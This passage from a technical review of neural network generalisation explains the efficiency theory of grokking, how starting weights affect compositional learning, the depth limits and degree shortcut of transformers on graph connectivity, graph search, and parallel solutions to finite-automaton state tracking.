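where L<sub>error</sub> is the loss on the answers, θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is correct, L<sub>error</sub> can still fall if the network gives its correct answers higher scores and so becomes more confident. Higher scores usually need larger weights, which the second term penalises. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If the rule is the more efficient of the two, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers.

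Grokking then needs three conditions: the network must contain one circuit that generalises and one that doesn't, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and it must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this with a small simulation in which two fixed lookup tables represented the circuits and gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each. When all three conditions held, the loss on unseen examples fell late, as in grokking. When the generalising table was less efficient, that loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, it fell together with the training loss. Song and Ye's smaller networks resemble this last case, since they learned the rule at least as fast as they memorised the answers.

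Memorisation should become less efficient as the dataset grows. Storing the answer to each new training pair takes larger weights, much as storing each exception did in Sagawa and colleagues' account of shortcuts in image classifiers. The rule already covers the new pair and needs no change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient and above which the rule is more efficient.

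Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorisation. They trained others on large datasets to isolate the rule, and kept those whose scores came almost entirely from the known circuit for modular addition. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the networks that used the rule did not. Efficiency varied a good deal with the starting weights, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the rule.

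The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. If a network has grokked and training continues on a dataset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient again and the network should lose the rule, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking". They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued with only a subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from near-perfect to near zero. The fall came at almost the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this too, because the strength of weight decay doesn't change which circuit is more efficient. Ordinary forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the networks saw no new examples in the second stage.

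Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended in "semi-grokking", a late rise to middling accuracy on unseen pairs (83% in one example). Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory allowed for semi-grokking without requiring it, and because Varma and colleagues suspect that longer training would have taken many of the six to full accuracy.

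Song and Ye's training set for a prime of 113 had 6,328 pairs. If the critical dataset size for division in their networks is even roughly similar to the one for addition, weight decay favoured the rule at every network size they tried, and network size affected only whether the networks memorised the answers first. This inference combines two different experimental designs, and Varma and colleagues used only one-layer networks, so their experiments don't show whether the critical dataset size changes as networks grow.

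The main gap in the theory is that networks also grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that gradient descent itself also favours efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. Neither they nor Song and Ye explain why the generalising circuit is slower to learn, though Song and Ye show that it isn't always slower. They also found that quadrupling weight decay roughly halved the time needed to generalise in networks trained on division modulo 113.

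### Earlier work on size and double descent

Researchers had already connected grokking with model size through "double descent", in which error on new data first falls as a model grows, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that both phenomena occur because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. In their account, the rules of thumb a network learns quickly already work fairly well on new data in double descent, before overfitting sets in. In grokking these rules work badly, so performance on new data stays poor until the network learns a pattern that generalises but takes longer to learn. They also varied the size of transformers trained on modular division and found that grokking can occur as model size increases, as well as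 over the course of training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, extended the idea of competition between memorising and generalising circuits to models and datasets of different sizes. In some cases, networks partly generalised before they had finished memorising. These papers described the different outcomes but did not predict the size at which one replaces another. Song and Ye tried to predict it with their timing experiments.

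*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) lists several frameworks that cover both double descent and grokking, and concludes that researchers do not fully understand how networks come to generalise in double descent.

Other researchers question whether parameter count is the right measure of size. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) replaces it with an effective number of parameters, which can differ between training and test inputs for the same network. In its experiments on double descent and grokking, performance on new data kept improving after the network had fitted the training data perfectly, while the two effective numbers diverged. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted test loss against the overall size of the weights and found a U-shaped curve, with the lowest loss at an intermediate size. They also produced grokking on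 ordinary data, including images of handwritten digits, by starting training with very large weights. Varma and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network memorises quickly and weight decay then takes a long time to shrink the weights to the useful range.

### Starting weights and complexity control

Two networks with the same number of parameters, layers and training data can learn different things if their starting weights differ in scale. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task in which a single answer reveals the difference.

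Each input is a number followed by two symbols, and each symbol stands for an operation. Symbol 1 adds 5, symbol 2 adds 1, symbol 3 subtracts 2 and symbol 4 subtracts 8. The network has to apply both operations to the number, so 23 followed by symbols 1 and 2 gives 29. Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 have correct answers in the training data. The pair 3, 4 has a deliberately wrong answer, which subtracts 6 instead of 10. The pair 4, 3 never appears in training.

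Given the pair 4, 3, a network that has learned the four separate operations will subtract 10, while one that treats the pair as a mirror image of 3, 4 will subtract 6. Networks with small starting weights tended to subtract 10. Those with larger weights subtracted 6, in some settings almost every time. With even larger weights, deep networks did badly even on pairs they had been trained on. The first two results held across a range of depths and in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

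Zhang and colleagues explain this by how much capacity each solution requires. A network that starts with small weights has to build up its capacity as it trains, so it tends to learn the solution that needs the least, which is four operations. With larger starting weights, it has enough capacity to learn ten mappings, one for each pair of symbols regardless of order. With very large weights, it can store the answer to each example separately. They found signs of this inside the networks. After training from small starting weights, the weights of different units pointed in a few shared directions, and the internal vectors for numbers were arranged by size. The networks that copied the mirror image showed no such order.

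A weakness of the experiment is that subtracting 6 is a reasonable guess. The order of two additions or subtractions doesn't matter, so mirror-image pairs should give the same answer. The copied answer is wrong only because the experimenters deliberately used a false answer for 3, 4. They also trained each network at nine learning rates and reported the highest score for each kind of answer, so the results show what a setting can produce more than what it usually produces.

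*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the study, removed the false answers and withheld both orders of one pair of operations, so there was no mirror image to copy. With large starting weights, the networks did badly on both new examples of familiar pairs and the withheld pairs. With smaller starting weights, they handled new examples of familiar pairs but failed on the withheld pairs, which makes their solution a shortcut in the sense used here. With the smallest, they did well on both. Zhang and colleagues call choosing the starting weights and weight decay together "complexity control", and they recommend small starting weights and strong decay for tasks that need reasoning.

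Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, found that smaller starting weights do not always lead to better generalisation. In this version of the task, the inputs are 16 symbols and the eight operations are random rearrangements of them. Ali trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations and tested it on the other 19. The starting weights had a standard deviation of g/√d, where d is the number of inputs to a layer and g sets the scale. Without weight decay, accuracy on the withheld pairs stayed between 13% and 17% at every scale. Accuracy peaked at 90% with moderate weight decay and a scale of 0.8. At a scale of 1.1, all 12 copies of the network reached at least 84%, but at 0.5 only 8 of 12 got more than half the withheld pairs right. Training had a fixed length, and Ali's theoretical model suggests that small starting weights slow the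 growth of the general solution more than they slow memorisation.

Ali also switched weight decay on for only a quarter of training, at four times its usual strength so that the total amount stayed the same. Accuracy on the withheld pairs was 74% to 93% when that quarter fell somewhere in the middle of training, comparable to the 91% from weight decay throughout. It was about 15% when weight decay was applied only in the first or only in the last quarter. Ali concludes that there is a critical window in which the network settles on one solution or the other. The early failure may instead come from applying strong weight decay at the very start, before the network has learned much, since the constant schedule also applied weight decay from the first step, at a quarter of the strength, and worked.

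The window did not appear in modular arithmetic, where well-chosen constant weight decay produced grokking five times as fast as weight decay applied for only part of training. It also did not appear on SCAN, which tests whether a model can follow new combinations of commands, because the small transformers failed under every schedule. These results come from a single-author study of small networks, with three copies trained for most settings.

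Song and Ye's few usable results on starting weights agree with the work on complexity control. When they doubled all the starting values, grokking began at about half the size at which the two times crossed, and when they halved them, it began almost exactly at the crossing. Each result comes from only two primes, so they are only weak evidence that larger starting weights let memorisation outpace generalisation in smaller networks.

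## Depth limits and the degree shortcut in graph connectivity

The networks that Song and Ye timed differed mainly in width. Depth matters because it limits how many steps a network can chain together. If some training problems need more steps than this limit allows, a network that runs the correct algorithm gets them wrong, and a shortcut may get more of them right. Ye and colleagues argue that this is how transformers come to learn a shortcut for a basic graph problem. In their experiments, removing the problems beyond the depth limit from the training data was enough to make the same network learn a solution that also worked on unfamiliar graphs.

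A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins a pair of nodes. The neural network receives the whole graph and has to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path of any length connects them.

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 nodes, where each possible edge had an 8% chance of being present. The networks saw each graph only once, and more than 10<sup>57</sup> graphs are possible, so memorising answers would not have helped. On new random graphs, the networks gave the right answer for every pair of nodes in almost every graph. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, in which every node has an edge to every other node in its clique.

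### Counting walks with matrix powers

An exact algorithm for connectivity needs only matrix multiplication. A matrix M represents the graph, with a row and a column for every node. An entry is 1 if its two nodes share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The 1s on the diagonal act as "self-loops", which allow a walk through the graph to pause at a node. The entry of M<sup>k</sup> for nodes i and j is the number of k-step walks from i to j, counting pauses as steps. It is positive exactly when the shortest path from i to j has at most k edges.

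In a chain of five nodes, numbered in order, the walks that start at node 1 are as follows.

| Steps | To node 1 | To node 2 | To node 3 | To node 4 | To node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (M) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (M<sup>2</sup>) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (M<sup>3</sup>) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (M<sup>4</sup>) | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

In a chain of four nodes, the two ends are three steps apart, so M<sup>3</sup> is enough to show that every pair is connected. In a chain of five, the entry for the two ends is still zero in M<sup>3</sup> and becomes nonzero only in M<sup>4</sup>. The power required is the graph's diameter, which Ye and colleagues define as the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes. A graph made of two separate ten-node chains has a diameter of 9, and one made of two separate cliques has a diameter of 1.

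### Three steps with one layer, nine with two

To find out how much of this a transformer can do, Ye and colleagues analyse a simplified version called the Disentangled Transformer. It has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, and each layer attaches its output to the end of a node's vector, where an ordinary transformer would add the two together. Every node starts with a vector that contains its own label and its row of M. For all n nodes together, that is h<sub>0</sub> = [I, M], where I is the table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A layer with weights W then computes

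Attn(h) = (1/n) ReLU(h W h<sup>T</sup>) h

where h<sup>T</sup> is h with rows and columns swapped, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end, the network adds up all the n × n blocks in its vectors, and a positive total for a pair means "connected".

Suppose W is the identity. Then h<sub>0</sub>h<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> is I + M<sup>2</sup>, and multiplying by h<sub>0</sub> again gives the blocks I + M<sup>2</sup> and M + M<sup>3</sup>, so one layer reaches the third power of M. In the four-node chain, nodes 1 and 3 share a neighbour, node 2, so the attention score between them is positive. Node 1 then copies node 3's list of neighbours, which includes node 4. The attention score covers two steps along the chain, and copying adds a third. In the five-node chain, node 1 shares no neighbour with node 4 and can't copy its list, so one layer can't link node 1 to node 5.

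After one layer, each node has a list of everything within three steps. In the second layer, each node copies the lists that overlap with its own. These belong to nodes up to six steps away and extend three steps further, so the node's reach grows to nine. Every further layer triples the reach, so L layers solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3<sup>L</sup>. This solution is parallel, since two layers cover a path that would take nine steps to follow one edge at a time.

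*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* had already proved that the depth the task requires grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Ye and colleagues also give an exact figure by proving that an L-layer network of this kind can handle at most 3<sup>L</sup> if none of its weights are negative.

The proof considers two cases. In the first, some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in some graph. We can then build a graph that preserves this mistake and has a chain of 3<sup>L</sup> + 1 steps elsewhere. The network fails on this graph, which is just beyond the limit, but because of the mistake rather than the long chain. In the second case, no layer makes such a mistake. Information then spreads by at most a factor of three per layer, so the two ends of the long chain get a score of zero. A network with non-negative weights therefore can't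 give a positive score to nodes more than 3<sup>L</sup> steps apart without also giving one to nodes that are not connected.

Trained networks had the same limits, although Ye and colleagues did not force the weights to be non-negative. A two-layer network trained on 24-node graphs was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine steps apart and unreliable beyond that. With three layers and 64-node graphs, the limit was 27 steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer was also unreliable beyond nine steps.

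The failure on chains and cliques is surprising because both test graphs have diameters within the limit for two layers. The network had enough depth to solve them but had learned something else.

### The algorithmic channel and the heuristic channel

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary. If someone renumbers them, the correct answers stay the same except for the new numbers. Ye and colleagues show what this symmetry implies for the weights if it holds in every layer and no weight is negative. The weights of a layer form a grid of n × n blocks, and within a block the weight that links node 1 to node 2 can't differ from the weight that links node 1 to node 7. Each block has room for only two values, one for a node paired with itself and one for a node paired with any other. In symbols,

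W = A⊗I + B⊗J

where J is a table filled with 1s, A and B are small tables with one number per block, and ⊗ means that each of these numbers multiplies its own copy of I or J.

The first term is the algorithmic channel. It compares two nodes' lists entry by entry, so it gives a positive score only if the lists overlap. Over several layers, it computes the powers of M. The identity weights in the previous example belong entirely to this channel.

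The second term is the heuristic channel. Multiplying a list by J adds up its entries and discards the information about which nodes they belonged to. What remains of a node's row in M is its degree, the number of its edges (plus one for the self-loop). If d<sub>i</sub> is this number for node i, then

(M J M)<sub>ij</sub> = d<sub>i</sub> d<sub>j</sub>

so the channel gives a high score to any two nodes that both have many edges, whether or not there is a path between them. On random graphs this works fairly well. Nodes with many edges mostly belong to the same large connected part, while nodes with few edges are often in small fragments.

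The degree shortcut fails on two separate cliques of ten nodes each. Every node has nine edges and a self-loop, which gives it degree 10, so the product of two nodes' degrees is 100 whether or not they are in the same clique. No threshold on the product can therefore separate connected pairs from unconnected ones. The shortcut fails on two separate chains for the same reason. Counting self-loops, inner nodes have degree 3 and end nodes have degree 2, so pairs in different chains give the same products as pairs in the same chain.

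Ye and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three layers from random weights, without imposing this structure. All of them ended up close to the form A⊗I + B⊗J, with nonzero components in both channels.

### Which training graphs reward the shortcut

The network's score z for a pair becomes a probability of being connected, φ = 1 − e<sup>−αz</sup>, where α is a positive constant. For a pair that isn't connected, the loss pushes the score down with a constant force α. For a connected pair, it pushes the score up with the force

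α (1 − φ) / φ

which depends on how confident the network already is. At a probability of 0.1 the upward force is nine times as strong as the downward force on an unconnected pair. At 0.5 they are equal, and at 0.9 the upward force is only a ninth as strong.

At the start of training, the network gives low probabilities to nearly all pairs, so the connected pairs have the most influence on its updates. Both channels grow because both raise the scores of connected pairs. In a one-layer network trained on eight-node graphs, this first phase took about 200 of 10,000 steps. Once the network is confident about the easy pairs, they have less influence, and the remaining errors determine how the heuristic channel changes.

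Training on a connected graph whose diameter exceeds the limit strengthens the heuristic channel. The algorithmic channel gives the graph's most distant pairs a score of zero, however large its weights become, so training keeps pushing those scores up strongly and only the degree shortcut can respond. The graph also has no unconnected pairs on which the shortcut could be wrong. Disconnected graphs penalise the shortcut, because it raises the scores of pairs in separate parts. Connected graphs within the limit have little effect on the shortcut once the network has learned them. A training set of only connected graphs would never penalise the shortcut, since every pair would be connected.

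Ye and colleagues prove that if the penalty outweighs the reward at the point where training settles, the weights of the heuristic channel are exactly zero there. The proof assumes the simplified transformer, non-negative weights that have the symmetric form from the start, a small amount of weight decay and the loss described above. It also assumes that the penalty outweighs the reward, rather than deriving this from the training data. The theorem therefore shows which graphs push training toward the heuristic and which push it away, but not how many graphs beyond the limit are too many.

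The main experiment also differs from the clearest case in the theory. A random graph with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 8% has about four nodes with no edges on average, so very few of the training graphs were connected. Most of the pressure towards the shortcut must have come from long connected parts inside disconnected graphs, where training both rewards and penalizes it. Pairs beyond the depth limit were probably rare too, since the two-layer transformer was unreliable on pairs more than nine steps apart yet got nearly every random graph entirely right. A few such pairs can still matter, because training pushes a connected pair's predicted probability up very strongly when it is close to zero.

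### Training only on graphs within the limit

If graphs beyond the limit cause the shortcut, training without them should prevent it. Ye and colleagues first tested this on the one-layer network, whose limit is three steps. When they trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the heuristic channel hardly grew, and almost all of the trained weights belonged to the algorithmic channel.

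They repeated the test with the ordinary two-layer transformer and 20-node graphs, leaving every graph with a diameter above 9 out of the training data. This network solved chains of up to ten nodes, which the one trained on unrestricted graphs could not. It also did better on two cliques. This is the best evidence in the paper that depth limits cause shortcuts, because the experiment changed the training data but not the network. The gain probably did not come from more practice on long paths, since the filter removed the graphs with the longest paths.

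The "ordinary" transformer was still a little unusual because it had a single attention head per layer, used a version of the ReLU attention from the theory, and received each node's row of the adjacency matrix directly. A language model has to assemble that information from a list of edges, which uses some of its layers.

Making the training graphs too easy also caused failure. Ye and colleagues trained one-layer networks with the maximum diameter set to 2, 3 or 4 and tested them on pairs of short chains. With a maximum of 2, the networks solved the shorter chains but not the longer ones. With 4, they had trouble with both and relied on the heuristic channel for pairs that were out of reach. A maximum of 3, which is the limit, gave the best results overall. The training data should therefore include graphs at the limit but none beyond it.

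The exclusion doesn't have to be complete. When Ye and colleagues mixed in a small share of graphs beyond the limit, the network still solved the two-chain graphs perfectly, even though its heuristic channel was not quite empty. Performance held up as long as the algorithmic channel made up roughly 90% of the weights by their measure. The share of graphs beyond the limit that a network can tolerate probably varies. In the 20-node experiment, an apparently small share did enough damage that filtering made a clear difference.

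### Why more layers did not help

Ye and colleagues report that networks with more layers also failed, as did every network in an extensive search over training settings. On the account above, adding layers should have been another remedy. Three layers reach 27 steps, and the shortest path between two nodes of a 20-node graph has at most 19 edges, so no graph exceeds a three-layer network's limit and the network should not learn the shortcut. Ye and colleagues give their result in one sentence, without scores for each depth, so it is unclear how badly the deeper networks failed or how many layers they had.

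Their explanation is that a network must be neither too shallow nor too deep for its training graphs. A three-layer network can handle paths of up to 27 steps, but 20-node graphs contain no paths that long, so it never trains on a graph at its limit. The one-layer experiments suggest that such graphs are necessary. This can only be part of the explanation, because the one-layer network trained on graphs that were too easy failed only on the longer chains and still solved the shorter ones. The test chains for the deeper networks need only nine steps, well below the three-layer limit, and a two-layer transformer learned to handle them from random 20-node graphs.

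Another possible reason is that any positive score counts as a "yes" under the theorem, while training rewards only high scores. An example is a two-layer network with the identity weights from before, applied to two ten-node chains. Only one nine-step walk joins the two ends of a chain, and the network divides by n, here 20, four times in computing M<sup>9</sup>, so the score for the two ends is 1/20<sup>4</sup>, or one in 160,000. The pair is within the limit and its score is positive, but the probability is practically zero. Until the algorithmic weights have grown much larger, training on this pair rewards the degree shortcut almost as strongly as training on a pair that is out of reach. Adding layers gives more distant pairs positive scores but doesn't make those scores large.

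Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, found a gap of this kind in a closely related model. A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so an experimenter can increase its depth after training without adding weights. Yang and colleagues trained one with three loops on four-node chains and tested it on pairs of 16-node chains. Three loops can reach 27 steps, and these chains need only 15, but the network got all pairs right only when it ran for six loops.

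With more than six loops it failed again. Yang and colleagues show that after t loops the network's internal table is

H<sub>t</sub> = E + γ<sup>(3<sup>t</sup> − 1)/2</sup> (P<sup>3<sup>t</sup></sup> − E)

where P is a version of the adjacency matrix whose rows add up to one, and every entry of E is 1 divided by the number of nodes. Like J in the heuristic channel, E treats all pairs alike. If γ is 1, the network does nothing but spread information along edges. Training settles on a value slightly below 1 whenever the training loops are too few to spread information evenly through each connected part, because leaning towards E then reduces the average error.

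That small bias grows quickly with further loops. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.91 after three loops, then with the same γ it is 0.42 after five, 0.07 after six and 0.0004 after seven. By then almost no information about the graph remains, and every pair looks connected. Extra depth therefore helps only within a limited range of loops. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1 and widens that range, but can also make training much slower. The model is even simpler than the Disentangled Transformer, so these results show how extra depth can fail but don't prove that Ye and colleagues' deeper networks failed that way.

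Results from another task also suggest that depth alone isn't enough. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) compares ordinary transformers of 8, 16 and 24 layers with a four-layer one on problems that require several "hops" of reasoning. The deeper networks often did better on problems like those in training, but they still failed on problems more complex than any they had trained on.

### Wider networks and larger graphs

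Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, found that making a model larger mostly did not make graph search easier to learn. In their task, every edge has a direction, and no path leads back to where it started. The network receives a list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by the "lookahead", roughly the number of steps a network has to search before it can tell the right branch from a wrong one.

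As in the work on connectivity, success depended heavily on the training graphs. In simple random graphs the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values are exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on such graphs had low accuracy at a lookahead of 5, although some of its training graphs had lookaheads that large. Saparov and colleagues then generated "balanced" graphs, in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't work. A network trained on these was almost perfect on all their test sets.

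Saparov and colleagues added difficult graphs to the training data and Ye and colleagues removed them, but both groups ended up with data in which the long searches a network can manage are common and those it can't manage are rare or absent. From the trained networks, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed a method in which each node stores the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges this set with the set stored by a node at its edge. The sets can double in size with every layer, so six layers are more than enough for a lookahead of 20, and even the hardest balanced graphs were within the depth limit.

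To check for this method, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights and inputs on 2,000 unseen graphs and traced which changes affected the answer. The method accounted for almost all the examples in the trained networks and was absent from an untrained one. But the networks merged only as much as training required. One trained on lookaheads up to 12 also worked at 13 and 14 but no higher, even though it had more layers than it needed.

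Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn even with balanced data and enough depth. They trained eight-layer networks of width 16 on graphs of increasing size, with 14 sets of starting weights for each size. The share of networks that had learned their training task after 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. With graphs fixed at 31 nodes, wider networks reached an early plateau sooner, but the amount of training needed to get past it had no discernible relation to network size. For modular division, by contrast, Song and Ye found that doubling the number of parameters roughly halved the time to generalise.

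These experiments are too narrow to show that scale does not help in general. They varied width in small networks that already had enough layers, with four runs per size, and results differed widely between runs. The networks also failed within a fixed training budget, and larger ones might succeed with more examples. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that much larger models may behave differently, and suggest looped models and a curriculum of easy to hard problems as possible remedies.

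Letting the network write out its steps helped only partly. In depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then goes back to try the next, the network has to choose only one move at a time. Three-layer networks learned this for every graph size that Saparov and colleagues tested, but larger graphs were again harder. With graphs of up to 35 nodes, larger networks learned from fewer examples, but each example took more computation, and they needed considerably more computation in total.

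### Later results on learning to search

Later theoretical work supports the suggestion about curricula. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search with written-out steps and apply it to unseen graphs. Their proof requires a carefully chosen set of training examples and idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It gives little indication of how many examples an ordinary network would need, which was the difficulty that Saparov and colleagues met.

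Ma and Sojoudi also calculate how extra layers help a network that writes out its steps. Two layers are enough to carry out the search. With k layers, for k of at least 3, the network can look 1 + 2<sup>k−3</sup> steps ahead before choosing a branch, which is two steps with three layers, five with five and nine with six. The extra layers let it avoid some dead ends, but a two-layer network can still find the goal by backtracking.

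*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers a network that can't see the graph in advance and discovers it by moving through it. The network is trained with rewards for reaching the goal, first on trees with one level of branches and then on trees with two. According to the theorems, a network trained this way can also search much deeper trees.

Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, returned to the question of scale with a different task. Each network learned about a single graph from training examples, which consisted of two nodes and whether a path leads from the first to the second. It then had to answer for pairs it hadn't seen, without ever receiving the graph itself as input. All the networks had four layers, and their node vectors ranged from 32 to 1,024 dimensions.

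Larger networks did better, for example, when the graph was a grid with edges running only right and up. In such a grid, there is a path from one node to another exactly when neither coordinate decreases, so a network that has learned the nodes' positions can compare them instead of following a path. Larger networks didn't improve comparably on 100 nodes divided into ten separate chains, because no such simple comparison of positions covers all the chains. Making the graph larger while keeping ten chains did help. The network stores the graph in its weights in this task, so the number of layers doesn't limit path length as it does when the network has to trace paths through its input.

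## Parallel and repeated computation in step-by-step tasks

In graph connectivity, two layers were enough for paths of nine steps because each layer combined what the previous one had collected. A similar saving is possible in tasks that seem to need one step at a time because each step changes something the next step depends on. Transformers often learn to solve such tasks with far fewer layers than steps, but their solutions tend to fail on sequences longer than those in training. Repeating one layer several times, instead of adding new layers, sometimes produces a solution that works on longer sequences.

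### Finite automata and parity

A finite automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads symbols one by one, and each new state depends only on the previous state and the current symbol:

q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>)

Here q<sub>t</sub> is the state after t symbols, σ<sub>t</sub> is the symbol at step t, and δ is the table of moves.

The parity automaton has two states, 0 and 1. Reading a 1 flips the state and reading a 0 leaves it alone. If the machine starts in state 0 and reads 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through the states 1, 1, 0, 1. This takes four updates, each of which needs the previous result. The other method is to count the three 1s and divide by two. The remainder, 1, is the final state.

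Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can count in a single layer. Attention adds up all the symbols so far in one operation, and the feed-forward part converts the total into a remainder.

### Combining moves instead of following states

Counting works for parity because the order of the flips doesn't matter. In most automata order does matter, but a network can still avoid following the states one by one. Each symbol defines a table that gives the new state for every possible old state. The network can merge two consecutive tables into one without knowing which state the machine was in. In the parity example, the symbols 1, 0 together amount to a flip and the symbols 1, 1 to no change, so all four amount to a flip.

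One layer merges neighbouring symbols into pairs, the next merges pairs into fours, and so on, so seven rounds cover 100 symbols. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton this way. The depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, the vector width with the number of states, and the feed-forward layers with the square of the number of states.

For some automata, the depth doesn't have to grow with the length of the sequence at all. One example is a triangle that someone can turn by a third of a circle or flip over, which gives six possible positions. A turn followed by a flip gives a different position from a flip followed by a turn, but a turn made after an odd number of flips has the same effect as a turn in the opposite direction made before them. A network can therefore count the flips before each turn, give the turn a plus sign if the count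 is even and a minus sign if it is odd, add up the signed turns, and take the remainder after division by three. This takes two rounds of counting, however long the sequence is. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, describe essentially this method for the six possible orders of three objects, which is the same problem in another form.

Liu and colleagues prove that every "solvable" automaton has a solution whose depth depends only on its number of states. Roughly, an automaton is solvable if it breaks down into counters that wrap round and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite. In their construction, the width can grow exponentially with the number of states. The feed-forward layers also get wider as sequences get longer, because they have to store a remainder for every possible count.

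Keeping track of the order of five objects is not solvable in this sense. No transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can do it for every input length unless two classes of circuits are equal. Whether they are equal is an open problem in complexity theory, but most researchers expect that they are not. The proof also assumes limited numerical precision. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) also uses algebraic structure to classify such tasks.

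### What training finds

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. A network saw at most a million of the more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, so memorising them would not have helped. The table gives the percentage of states that the best of 20 runs got right on new sequences. (An even reordering is one that takes an even number of swaps.)

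| Task | States | Solvable | 2 layers | 6 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | yes | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Even reorderings of four objects | 12 | yes | 35.4 | 82.3 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| All reorderings of four objects | 24 | yes | 17.6 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| Even reorderings of five objects | 60 | no | 23.1 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
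| All reorderings of five objects | 120 | no | 11.8 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

For each of the 19 automata, at least one network got more than 99% of the states right. These networks can't have used one layer per step, because they had at most 16 layers and the tasks had 100 steps.

The depth the networks needed doesn't closely follow the division into solvable and unsolvable tasks. Reordering four objects took about as many layers as reordering five. When only even reorderings were allowed, five objects took fewer layers than four, although the four-object task is contained in the five-object one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger task may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information about each step. They report these scores for only one sequence length, although most of the tasks also worked with longer sequences. They did not try to distinguish fixed depth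 from logarithmic depth.

The best of 20 runs overstates how well a typical run does. One layer is enough for parity in theory, but the median run with eight layers got only 85% of the states right, and the median passed 99% only with 16 layers. More layers could also lower accuracy. On the task of tracking three independent parity bits, the best score fell from 100% with ten layers to 81% with 16, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

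They did not work out which parallel solution each network had learned, but they found a good clue in one task. In this task, a marker moves left or right along a line with a wall at each end, and a move into a wall has no effect. Two layers are enough in theory, since the network can find the marker's last visit to a wall and add up the moves since then. In trained networks, some attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) gave high weight to visits to a wall and none to anything before the latest visit. This matches the theoretical solution, though attention weights alone don't prove that the network used it.

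### Longer sequences and written-out steps

The parity networks made more mistakes when the share of 1s differed from that in training, especially when there were unusually few 1s. During training, low counts occurred mostly near the start of a sequence, so the networks may have learned to associate the count with position. Randomly shifting the position labels in training greatly improved accuracy on low counts, which supports this explanation.

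The transformers' accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, and shifting the positions only partly helped. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state after every symbol, had perfect accuracy on both tests. It applies the same update at every step, so a longer sequence only means more updates, and it never needs the remainder of a total it hasn't seen. With five objects, the transformers' accuracy also dropped as more intermediate states were left out of the training data, while the LSTMs' did not.

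Liu and colleagues then trained transformers to work step by step. They placed the correct state after each symbol in the training sequences, so the network could predict the next state from the last state and the new symbol. At test time, the network added each state it predicted to the sequence. A network trained this way can still learn the same parallel solution as before, without using the states, so Liu and colleagues also biased attention towards recent tokens. With both changes, the transformer solved parity perfectly on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of 1s.

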